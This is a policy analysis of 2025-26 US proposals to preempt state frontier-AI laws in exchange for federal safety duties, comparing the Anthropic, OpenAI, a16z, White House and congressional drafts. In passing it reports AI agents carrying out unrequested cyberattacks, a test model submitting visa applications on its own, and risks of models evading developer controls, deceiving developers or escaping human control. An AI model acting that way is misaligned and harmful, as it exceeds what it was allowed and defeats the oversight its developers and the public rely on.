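The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 treats as catastrophic, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them if payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.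 The draft would also preempt some state AI laws.

AI safety advocates objected strongly to Anthropic's draft bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that the draft left export controls and other national security powers in place, and that a power to halt models needed protection against abuse. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, answered that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterward. He added that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be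 the government's only source of information from inside the company.

Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety law only with "a very strong federal standard". That is stricter than Amodei's June 2025 offer, which required only a disclosure standard. The draft is also hard to reconcile with the condition Anthropic set in June 2026. The framework would have let an agency act on a significant risk of catastrophe, but the draft required an imminent one and still preempted state law. Cimino said the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, and that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a bill that put no limits on regulation.

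Anthropic then promised changes to the bill, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino said the revised text would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. Keeping a state role in evaluator standards goes further than the June framework, which had listed evaluator licensing among the functions Congress could take over.

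Amodei's own proposals had meanwhile gone well beyond the draft. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was speeding up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Cimino said some of these ideas were too new to put into the draft.

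On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law require such access and limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that cites Reuters. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

### Whether such rules favor incumbents

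A common objection to such proposals is that large companies ask for regulation to keep out smaller rivals. Readers raised it in the comments on Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years* (2025) within hours of Amodei's first article. One added that a law requiring what the leading companies already do voluntarily would not address their more harmful practices. The comments are anonymous, but the reasoning has some merit, because compliance has fixed costs that burden small companies more than large ones.

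Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it shapes the rules for its own benefit. Its main reply is that small companies would be exempt. In 2025 it said it wanted to avoid burdening start-ups and invited them to comment on the thresholds. It also argued for requiring the disclosures companies were already making, because they could otherwise stop as their models became more dangerous. Amodei has written that Anthropic advocates regulation even when it faces the accusation of regulatory capture. In a post that Fortune quoted in August 2026, he conceded that people suspect companies of always looking for new ways to exploit them.

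The exemption largely answers the objection for start-ups. Under the 2026 framework, a company that earns less than $500 million from AI and spends less than $1 billion on AI research would have no duties. The exemption answers the objection less well for a well-funded challenger just above those thresholds, which would have to pay for evaluations, reports every six months and a security program strong enough to resist insiders.

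The 2025 proposal would have required little new from Anthropic, which already published a similar safety policy and system cards. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the 2026 framework, since release bans and revenue-based fines would affect the biggest developers most, including Anthropic. But Hashim thought the October draft read as though Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. An established company can benefit from a weak federal law that displaces stronger state laws, even if that law exempts every start-up.

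## OpenAI's and Andreessen Horowitz's proposals

OpenAI asked for preemption almost three months before Amodei's first article and offered much less in return. Under its initial proposal, states would lose their power over frontier models, and companies could choose whether to cooperate with the federal government. By June 2026, OpenAI was proposing mandatory audits and government testing. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants a similar limit on state power but would ask developers to disclose only a few basic facts.

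### From voluntary cooperation to binding duties

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, put preemption first among the company's March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan. He suggested a voluntary partnership between the federal government and AI companies. The Commerce Department would oversee it, perhaps through the US AI Safety Institute, which the administration later renamed CAISI. The government would learn about the companies' models. In return, the companies would get classified intelligence on threats, an easier path to federal contracts, and relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year.

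That relief included preemption of state rules on "frontier model security", with California's vetoed SB 1047 as the example. Only participating companies would receive it, which gave companies a reason to join, since state laws could still bind those that stayed out. Lehane didn't say how much companies would have to share to keep their protection, and the public would not necessarily learn any of it. He acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress.

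His main argument was about competition with China. States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, so he thought heavy state regulation would help developers such as DeepSeek. But the same argument applies to any federal duty on American developers, including the duties OpenAI now supports.

By August 2025, California was close to passing SB 53. OpenAI (2025) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom recommending that the state not duplicate other governments' rules on frontier safety. The company had just said it would sign the European Union's code of practice for AI, which it thought already covered much of what California was considering. It had also committed to CAISI evaluations. In a post introducing the letter, OpenAI proposed that companies follow federal and global guidelines, which would give other states a model. Following the federal guidelines was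 still voluntary.

### The 2026 blueprint

OpenAI's position had changed considerably by June 2, 2026, when it published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal legislation. The company called its new approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states first develop common rules and Congress then adopts them nationally. It wanted the California, New York and Illinois laws to be the foundation of a federal law that would go further. Companies would have to:

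- evaluate models for severe risks, add appropriate safeguards, and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable;
- publish safety frameworks and transparency reports;
- hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance;
- report critical safety incidents;
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders;
- refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers.

Companies that broke these rules would face penalties, though OpenAI gives no amounts. OpenAI also rules out a blanket exemption from liability for severe harm.

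Some of these duties are stricter than California's. For example, companies would have to report a theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt. But OpenAI would limit incident reports to deployed models, which could exclude problems a model caused during testing.

CAISI would take on its role in stages. Congress would first make it permanent and give it funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

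OpenAI's proposal would let the government examine a model earlier than Anthropic's framework would, but give it less power to act on what it finds. Hashim, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought it unclear what should happen if an evaluation suggested that a model was too dangerous to deploy. OpenAI would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not had a recognized safety evaluation, which would give companies a commercial reason to cooperate. Read literally, though, the ban would not cover a model that had been evaluated and done badly.

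CAISI would also certify private organizations to carry out periodic technical assessments, separate from the annual audits. These would cover what pre-release tests can miss, such as models that a company uses only in-house. OpenAI's priority for the assessments is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. OpenAI thinks this could become the most consequential safety issue of the next decade.

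OpenAI deals with preemption in one sentence. It wants Congress to override state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks" once the federal framework is "in place". States would keep control of areas such as youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, and AI education. State laws on discrimination or privacy would presumably survive too, since they address other risks. OpenAI proposes no sunset.

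Defining preemption by risk makes it broader than Bullock's one-to-one approach, because a state law could be preempted even if the federal law had no counterpart to it. California's AB 1864, for example, would require gene synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards. It would put no duties on AI developers, but it is partly a defense against AI-enabled biological threats. OpenAI endorsed the bill in September and presumably doesn't want to preempt it, but a court could read the blueprint's wording as covering it.

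### Is preemption the best-specified part?

Fatima Faisal Khan annotated the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology. She concluded that the blueprint specified its faster structural elements, "preemption above all", far more fully than its measurement methods, thresholds and assessors. Her main worry was that if Congress preempted state law first, companies could be free of state rules before the federal system could function.

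Khan's conclusion misdescribes what the text says about preemption. OpenAI devotes pages to CAISI and outside assessors but only one sentence to displacing state law. In her note on that sentence, Khan warns that the courts will have to define "the same frontier safety risks" unless Congress does so precisely. Preemption is different because it needs no preparation. A statute can displace state law the day it takes effect, but CAISI can't run an evaluation until someone has worked out how.

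Parts of OpenAI's blueprint are unfinished. OpenAI concedes that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, and proposes that CAISI develop one with the developers' help. Khan objects that companies would then help decide which of their own models count as dangerous. The blueprint also refers to "large" developers and the "most capable" models without giving a number for either, although Ball and Anthropic both proposed specific thresholds.

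There are also few assessors. Khan asks why the government should build a private assessment industry for roughly five frontier developers when it could do the work itself. Private assessors make sense when there are too many companies for an agency to handle, as with cloud services. A government team, an option OpenAI doesn't discuss, would also avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a developer pays its own assessor.

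Khan's complaint that "severe risk" has no definition is less serious, because Congress could borrow one from the state laws that OpenAI wants to build on. The same applies to her warning about incident reports. She points out that the government still hasn't settled what counts as a reportable incident under a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks, but three states have already defined a critical safety incident for AI.

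The gap Khan fears would probably be smaller than her summary suggests. OpenAI wants the federal framework in place before preemption, though it doesn't say whether the framework must be working by then or only enacted. Even if it only has to be enacted, Congress could replace most of the state duties quickly. Khan calls disclosure the most build-ready part of the blueprint and says whistleblower protection is among the easiest to legislate. CAISI's evaluations before release would take the longest to set up, but no state law requires them, so a delay there wouldn't leave a state duty unreplaced. Audits are the main state duty that might take longer to replace. Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028, and a federal one might start later if it had to wait for common standards and qualified auditors. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement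 was working.

The deadline rule, which lets a developer release its model if the evaluation is late, is harder to defend. Khan observes that it would make the testing requirement weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and she suggests a time-limited extension instead. She accepts that there are good reasons not to let one government body decide what a company may release. But publishing a warning does not stop a dangerous release, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

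### Andreessen Horowitz's five facts

Andreessen Horowitz presents itself as a defender of start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech". In April 2025 it opposed AI transparency mandates as unconstitutional and especially harmful to start-ups, Axios (2025) reported. By late that year it was willing to accept a short national disclosure rule. Under a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the developer of a base model, the general-purpose model underneath other products, would state:

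- who built it;
- when it was released and what period its training data covers;
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it supports;
- which languages it supports;
- its terms of service or license.

Less powerful models would be exempt. The firm compares the list to a nutrition label. It argues that the Constitution may not allow the government to compel disclosures that are controversial, nonfactual or unduly burdensome, which helps explain why the list is so short. People are unlikely to dispute which languages a model supports, but a company's judgment about whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon is more open to dispute.

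The list therefore contains nothing about catastrophic risk. It resembles the transparency report California requires, without the risk assessments. The firm also argues that start-ups can't afford to comply with broad disclosure rules. This is a weak argument against the state frontier laws because their main duties don't apply to start-ups.

In exchange, Congress would take the lead on regulating model development. States could still punish harmful uses of AI under their laws on consumer protection, civil rights, children's safety and mental health, and their courts would still hear tort claims. The firm doesn't name the state laws it would displace, but they would probably include SB 53 and its counterparts, which regulate developers directly. If so, developers would no longer have to publish safety frameworks or report incidents under state law, and would have to provide the five facts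 instead.

| | OpenAI, March 2025 | OpenAI, June 2026 | a16z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | None required | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, evaluation findings | Five facts about a model |
| Outside review | None required | Annual audits and periodic technical assessments | None required |
| Federal testing | Voluntary | Mandatory before release, with no power to block | An optional federal testing program |
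| State laws displaced | Frontier security rules, for participating companies | Laws on the same frontier safety risks | Laws on model development |

On national security, the firm suggests that a federal office could test models for dangerous capabilities, without requiring developers to submit them. It argues that AI creates no net new cyber risk because AI strengthens both attackers and defenders. That holds only if defenders can fix vulnerabilities as fast as attackers find them, and the argument is harder to apply to biological weapons.

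The firm offers more on child safety. Children under 13 would need parental consent to use AI services, parents of teenagers would get controls, and companies would need protocols for users who talk about suicide. These measures might appeal to some child safety groups, but they give people worried about catastrophic risk little reason to accept preemption. The firm also faced opposition from state politicians. The Daily Upside reported around the time of the roadmap's release that nearly 300 state lawmakers had signed a letter against curtailing state AI laws.

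### OpenAI on the FRONTIER Act and state laws

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026), Lehane called the Great American AI Act draft "a productive step forward". He wanted states to keep to safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, and warned them against "policy creep". He thought federal experts should handle highly technical reviews.

Weeks later, in August, OpenAI urged California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor those models for behavior that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The request followed security incidents at OpenAI, and an expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) doubted that safety was the company's only motive.

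In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on September 9 to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. He wrote that OpenAI would keep supporting state laws until then, and listed SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and a proposed audit requirement in Massachusetts as measures it had supported. He also endorsed AB 1864 and three other California bills, on independent AI assessments, standards for AI auditors, and companion chatbots for minors.

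The assessment bill, SB 813, is somewhat at odds with Lehane's July warning about technical reviews by states. He said OpenAI still preferred federal assessments but thought California could set the rules while Congress failed to act. He attributed the company's reconsideration of some bills to a recent jump in AI capabilities. The post doesn't mention preemption, but it recommends the June blueprint, which includes preemption, as the path to a federal law.

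Six days later, Lehane told lawmakers at a Washington roundtable that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. The blueprint had already called for such a mandate in June, so the new step was supporting a bill that contained one. As introduced in July, the bill also preempted state law.

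Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that OpenAI's president and a16z back super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. These super PACs were spending heavily to promote a national framework that would override state rules. This doesn't strictly contradict OpenAI's support for state laws, since under reverse federalism those laws are a step toward a federal law that replaces them. But California legislators who strengthen SB 53 at OpenAI's request have no assurance that Congress will keep the stronger version.

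### Trade groups and audits

Trade groups welcomed a single national standard when the draft Great American AI Act came out in June 2026, but not all of them welcomed the requirements that came with it. TechNet, which represents technology executives, said the draft should advance a conversation about setting clear national rules and avoiding conflicting state ones. NetChoice, a technology trade association, called the draft "a great start" but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". It feared that audits and data-sharing requirements would put entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records at risk.

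AI safety groups generally supported the audits. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, thought having no outside auditors was riskier than relying on them, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). NetChoice's concern about secrecy is reasonable, because auditors can't check much unless they see unredacted documents. But the draft's audits would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which excludes most entrepreneurs. Confidentiality rules like Illinois's could also protect trade secrets while keeping the audits.

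## The White House's approach in 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for roughly the preemption that Andreessen Horowitz wanted, but without the five disclosures the firm had proposed. Its plan is the clearest example of preemption with almost no frontier standard in return. Over the next nine months, without a new statute, the administration set up reviews of new models, forced one model off the market and got developers to promise to hire auditors. Those steps changed what each side could gain from trading preemption for a federal standard.

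### The March recommendations

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a four-page list of proposals for Congress. The December 2025 executive order had told two presidential advisers to prepare it, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, an analysis from CSET, a Georgetown University research center.

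The White House wanted Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It named three things that states should not be allowed to do:

- regulate AI development;
- penalize developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully;
- unduly burden people's use of AI for anything they could lawfully do without it.

States could still enforce generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. They would also keep their zoning powers over data centers and their rules on how state bodies, such as police forces and public schools, use AI. The plan goes further than the ten-year moratorium of 2025 in that it has no expiration date.

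SB 53 and the RAISE Act would almost certainly count as regulating AI development. A law on companion chatbots for minors is harder to classify, because it protects children but applies specifically to AI.

The phrase "undue burden" adds to the uncertainty because, as Just Security points out, it has no established meaning in federal preemption law. It comes from constitutional case law on interstate commerce, in which courts weigh a state law's burden against its local benefits. If Congress adopted the phrase, companies might have to litigate one state law after another to learn which still bound them, though they want preemption largely to avoid such uncertainty. The plan's bar on regulating AI development requires no weighing of burdens and benefits, so state frontier laws are among those the plan would most clearly displace.

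The White House offered the least in return for preempting state laws on frontier AI. Its only recommendation on frontier risk was that Congress ensure that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand frontier models, and that they make plans for any national security concerns, partly by consulting developers. Developers would not have to publish, test or report anything. The White House also asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, preferring existing regulators and industry-led standards.

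Under the plan, AI services likely to attract minors would need age checks and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The plan would also protect households from higher electricity bills caused by new data centers, and Congress would consider a law against unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. These measures might win over parents' groups or performers, but they do nothing for people who value SB 53 for addressing catastrophic risk.

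### The administration's reasons and Mowshowitz's objection

In a statement released with the plan, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), the White House said the rules had to be uniform because conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation and the country's position in the global AI race. The plan adds that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* makes a similar case, calling state AI laws confusing, contradictory and costly. It also agrees that Congress should not create a new rulemaking body.

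The interstate argument is a good reason for the federal government to take responsibility for frontier models, but a much weaker reason to stop the states from regulating them while it imposes no duties of its own. If a model's dangers are a matter of national security, that is a reason for federal rules at least as strong as the state rules Congress would displace.

Mowshowitz made essentially this objection. He thought the plan would override state law where it mattered most and replace it with almost nothing, and that its main purpose was to get rid of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He also doubted that existing regulators could fill the gap. Each oversees a sector such as medicine or transport, and none is responsible for the risk that a very capable model escapes human control.

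Mowshowitz liked some parts of the plan. He was glad that the administration had accepted the need to legislate through Congress, and he especially liked a section protecting AI companies from federal pressure over their models' outputs. Dean Ball, who supported the plan, liked that section too. Mowshowitz could imagine accepting a well-drafted bill along these lines if it exempted state laws on frontier risk from preemption, though those are probably the laws that frontier developers most want preempted.

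His reading of the clause on third parties is more debatable. He took it to mean that even negligent developers would bear no responsibility for users' crimes. The White House wrote only that states should not "penalize" developers for those crimes, and it left generally applicable laws in place, which could include ordinary negligence law. But its section on children also warned Congress against "open-ended liability", so his worry has some basis.

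PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* reported that some safety advocates wanted Senator Blackburn and other influential Republicans to hold out for protections against catastrophic risk. The advocates' argument became stronger within weeks because of a new AI model.

### Mythos, the June order and Fable 5

Before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, administration officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI, Bullock writes, and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. After Mythos proved skilled at finding software vulnerabilities, senior officials began to talk about balancing innovation and safety. Some considered requiring a license before a model's release, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new drugs.

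President Trump canceled a May 21 signing ceremony for an executive order on AI because he disliked its text, Newsday reported. He told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a version on June 2 without a ceremony. The order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days.

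The National Security Agency leads the reviews, which evaluate whether a model could help carry out cyberattacks. Developers don't have to take part, and the government gains no power to approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The administration had not given up on preemption. The White House's fact sheet for the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the December 2025 order against state AI laws among the president's achievements.

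The detailed terms of the reviews were not public. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organizations urged Trump on September 9 to publish them. While the terms stay confidential, outsiders cannot judge whether the federal reviews are an adequate substitute for any state requirement.

On June 12, ten days after the administration signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department imposed compulsory export controls on Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, and prohibited Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to it. Bullock says this meant in practice withdrawing the model from the public altogether, presumably because Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality.

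Bullock objects to how the government made the decision, but takes no position on whether it was wise, since people disagreed about how serious the underlying vulnerability was. Officials were apparently caught by surprise and used powers that Congress had not designed for AI and that may not have been lawful for this purpose. The company got no due process. He calls the result a "de facto licensing regime". A single order that lasted a few weeks is weak evidence of a regime, but it showed every other developer that the government could take a model off the market without warning.

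### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn the administration returned to voluntary measures. On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The same day, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

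On October 4 Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission. It adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes its first tasks. The president's science advisers will write a report on risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and vice chair, will build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards).

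The task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But participants in the October meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules. The warning system could therefore cover more kinds of incident than the state laws do, but without the fines California can impose on a company that fails to report.

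The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some on December 3 (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

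If the companies keep to these dates, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins. But unlike the Illinois law, the federal pledges don't commit the companies to publishing any findings or to completing an audit by a set date.

The pledges may still carry some legal weight. If a company publicly promises an audit and doesn't carry one out, the Federal Trade Commission might have a case for deception. That would depend on what each company had promised and on whether the commission wanted to sue a company that was cooperating with its own chairman.

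### Does executive control strengthen the case for a trade?

Developers originally wanted a federal law mainly to protect them from the states. Since June 2026 they have also had reason to want one to protect them from the executive branch. A statute could specify what evidence the Commerce Department needs before it restricts a model, how long a restriction lasts, and how a company can challenge it in court. Anthropic had already asked for such limits.

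A new statute would give developers that protection only if it also limited the government's existing powers. The government could still use export control law unless Congress amended it. Developers might then face existing powers as well as any new ones, such as the emergency powers in the July FRONTIER Act.

Safety advocates have a different reason to hurry. The federal measures of 2026 depend on the president choosing to continue them and, for the most part, on the companies choosing to cooperate. The pre-release reviews cover cyberattacks but not biological weapons or loss of control.

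Bullock also thinks AI could require serious regulation within ten years, and possibly within two. He argues that only the federal government has the resources for that work, and that an agency should start now because it can't acquire the necessary expertise in a few months. He would want the legal structure in place even under a commerce secretary who has signaled skepticism about AI safety, because a later emergency might create the political will to use it.

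None of this shows that preemption is a fair trade for a federal statute. Bullock thinks federal legislation is urgent but opposes broad preemption. California's law did not cause the Fable 5 restriction, and repealing it would not prevent another one. If developers now want a federal statute for their own protection, safety advocates should be able to concede less to get one.

The events of 2026 also made the state laws more valuable as a safeguard. Between March and December, the administration went from proposing no duties for frontier developers to considering licensing, then shut off a model, then relied on pledges. California's law, which requires public documents and provides for fines, was in force throughout. Replacing it with a federal regime would make safety depend more on an executive branch that had changed its approach several times.

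The frontier AI bills before Congress in late 2026 give this counterargument some support. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that none of the three leading bills would preempt stronger state laws, and call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". But only one of the three had a Republican backer on December 4. The bills are good evidence of what their sponsors think they can ask for, but weaker evidence that Congress will pass a frontier law without preemption. Developers still want a single rulebook, and the president could veto a bill that didn't provide one.

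The counterargument succeeds against broad preemption. It is less decisive against one-to-one preemption, which would cost the states much less.

### The president's position in December 2026

By early December, Trump had accepted outside auditors, early access to models and incident reports, none of which had been in the March plan. He wanted companies to agree to these measures voluntarily, and he called the accord "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, but the pledges were still voluntary on December 6.

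Hashim and colleagues nevertheless describe his approach as close to licensing. They write that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company that remembers Fable 5 may treat a voluntary review as compulsory.

The March recommendations remain the fullest statement of what Trump wants from Congress on preemption. The autumn pledges do not change state law, so a company that hires an auditor by December 31 must still comply with SB 53. The March terms will be harder to pass after Democrats take control of Congress in January. The task force's 120-day period ends in mid-February 2027.

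## The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, two days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary model reviews. The draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire outside assessors. The Future of Privacy Forum called it one of the first bipartisan attempts in Congress to deal with both frontier safety and preemption.

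### What each sponsor conceded

Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill, according to Bullock. Trahan had favored stricter AI oversight, and she wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyber capabilities led her to support the bill. Obernolte accepted mandatory duties and outside audits, and Trahan accepted broad preemption.

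Trahan's concession brought political pressure at home in Massachusetts, where ARI launched an advertising campaign that week urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Four other representatives, two from each party, joined in releasing the draft, but neither sponsor appeared to have the backing of party leaders.

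The sponsors gave their reasons in a joint Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They wanted to extend protections that a few states had enacted to every American, and to give companies one set of rules. The first reason is weak for frontier models, because when a company publishes a safety framework to comply with California law, people in every state can read it, and it covers the models they all use. The second reason is stronger, particularly if later state laws diverge.

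### The federal duties

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) uses the states' computing threshold of 10^26 operations but adds a revenue test for every developer. Developers with annual revenue of $50 million or less would have no frontier duties, however powerful their models. Those with more than $50 million would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million would also have to publish and follow a frontier AI framework and hire outside assessors. California's law requires transparency and incident reports from frontier developers of any size, so a well-funded laboratory with no product would have fewer duties under the draft than under California's law.

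The framework covers the same subjects as the state versions, in places almost word for word. The main difference is that the Commerce Department could write rules on it. Bullock stresses the department's power to set a minimum quality for the documents, which would let it reject a framework as thin as xAI's. The department could also issue rules on the "thresholds" and "methodologies" for managing catastrophic risk. That might let it override the thresholds a company chose, which California's law does not allow.

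The draft's incident reporting rules would be stricter than state law in some ways and looser in others. A theft of model weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, as would any failure of a model's safeguards. But the draft omits the state provision on models that deceive their developers, and it uses California's 15-day reporting deadline rather than the shorter one in New York and Illinois. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Read literally, this rule replaces the report to CAISI, which might never hear about the most urgent cases. That is probably a drafting mistake, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes both kinds of report as going to CAISI.

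The draft's outside assessment requirement goes furthest beyond state law. Every six months, a large developer would hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by CAISI. The IVO would see unredacted records, question staff, and assess whether the company was complying with the law and whether its safeguards were adequate. It would have seven days to tell CAISI if it learned that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, and seven days to refer a violation to the Justice Department if it determined that the violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

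The draft defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. None of the state laws contains such a standard. The standard is permissive because a developer that forecast enormous benefits could justify a large risk, and assessors have no agreed method for estimating the benefits or the risk.

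The draft also leaves unclear what would happen if an IVO found the safeguards inadequate. A company could be fined for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or misrepresenting its findings, but not for ignoring the IVO's recommendations. Bullock thinks CAISI might fill this gap through rulemaking, but he would prefer an explicit enforcement power because courts have become skeptical of agencies that read their authority broadly.

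| | June draft | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Always a reportable incident | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Outside review | Every six months, covering compliance and adequacy | Every year in Illinois, covering compliance |
| Who sees the findings | CAISI and participating state attorneys general | In Illinois, the public sees a summary and a redacted copy |
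| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, counted daily | $1 million per violation; $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois |

The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the federal penalties might be less stringent than the states', which have no clear daily cap. But the federal penalties accrue daily, so they could be much larger for a continuing violation. A company that left its framework unpublished for 100 days could owe $100 million.

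The whistleblower section is weaker. It protects employees who report violations of federal law, as state laws already do, but not those who report serious dangers that involve no violation. Bullock considers this a serious defect because AI development could endanger the public without breaking the law. Trahan's office signaled that it might fix both this section and the enforcement gap.

Preemption would take effect on enactment, but companies would have up to a year to publish their first frameworks and hire their first IVOs. California could therefore lose its power to enforce its framework requirement as much as a year before the federal one began. The preemption clause and the disclosure and audit sections all expire three years after enactment, so companies might have only two years of those duties in exchange for three years of protection from the states.

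### What the preemption clause covers

The clause bars states and local governments from having or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The draft defines a model as a set of trained weights. Development means what a developer does to a model before deployment, including:

- deciding the objectives of training or fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose);
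- training the model or substantially modifying its weights;
- evaluating whether the model is safe or capable enough to deploy.

The clause applies to models of any size, but the federal disclosure duties apply only to frontier models. The developer of a small model would therefore be protected from state rules on training without taking on those duties.

The draft has three exemptions from preemption. States would keep their laws of general applicability and their common-law remedies, including product liability claims. They could regulate activities that occur when a model is deployed or afterward, such as offering or using a product built on it. They could also exercise any power the draft gives them. For example, state attorneys general could choose to receive companies' reports and sue to enforce the federal rules.

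### A law's label and its effect

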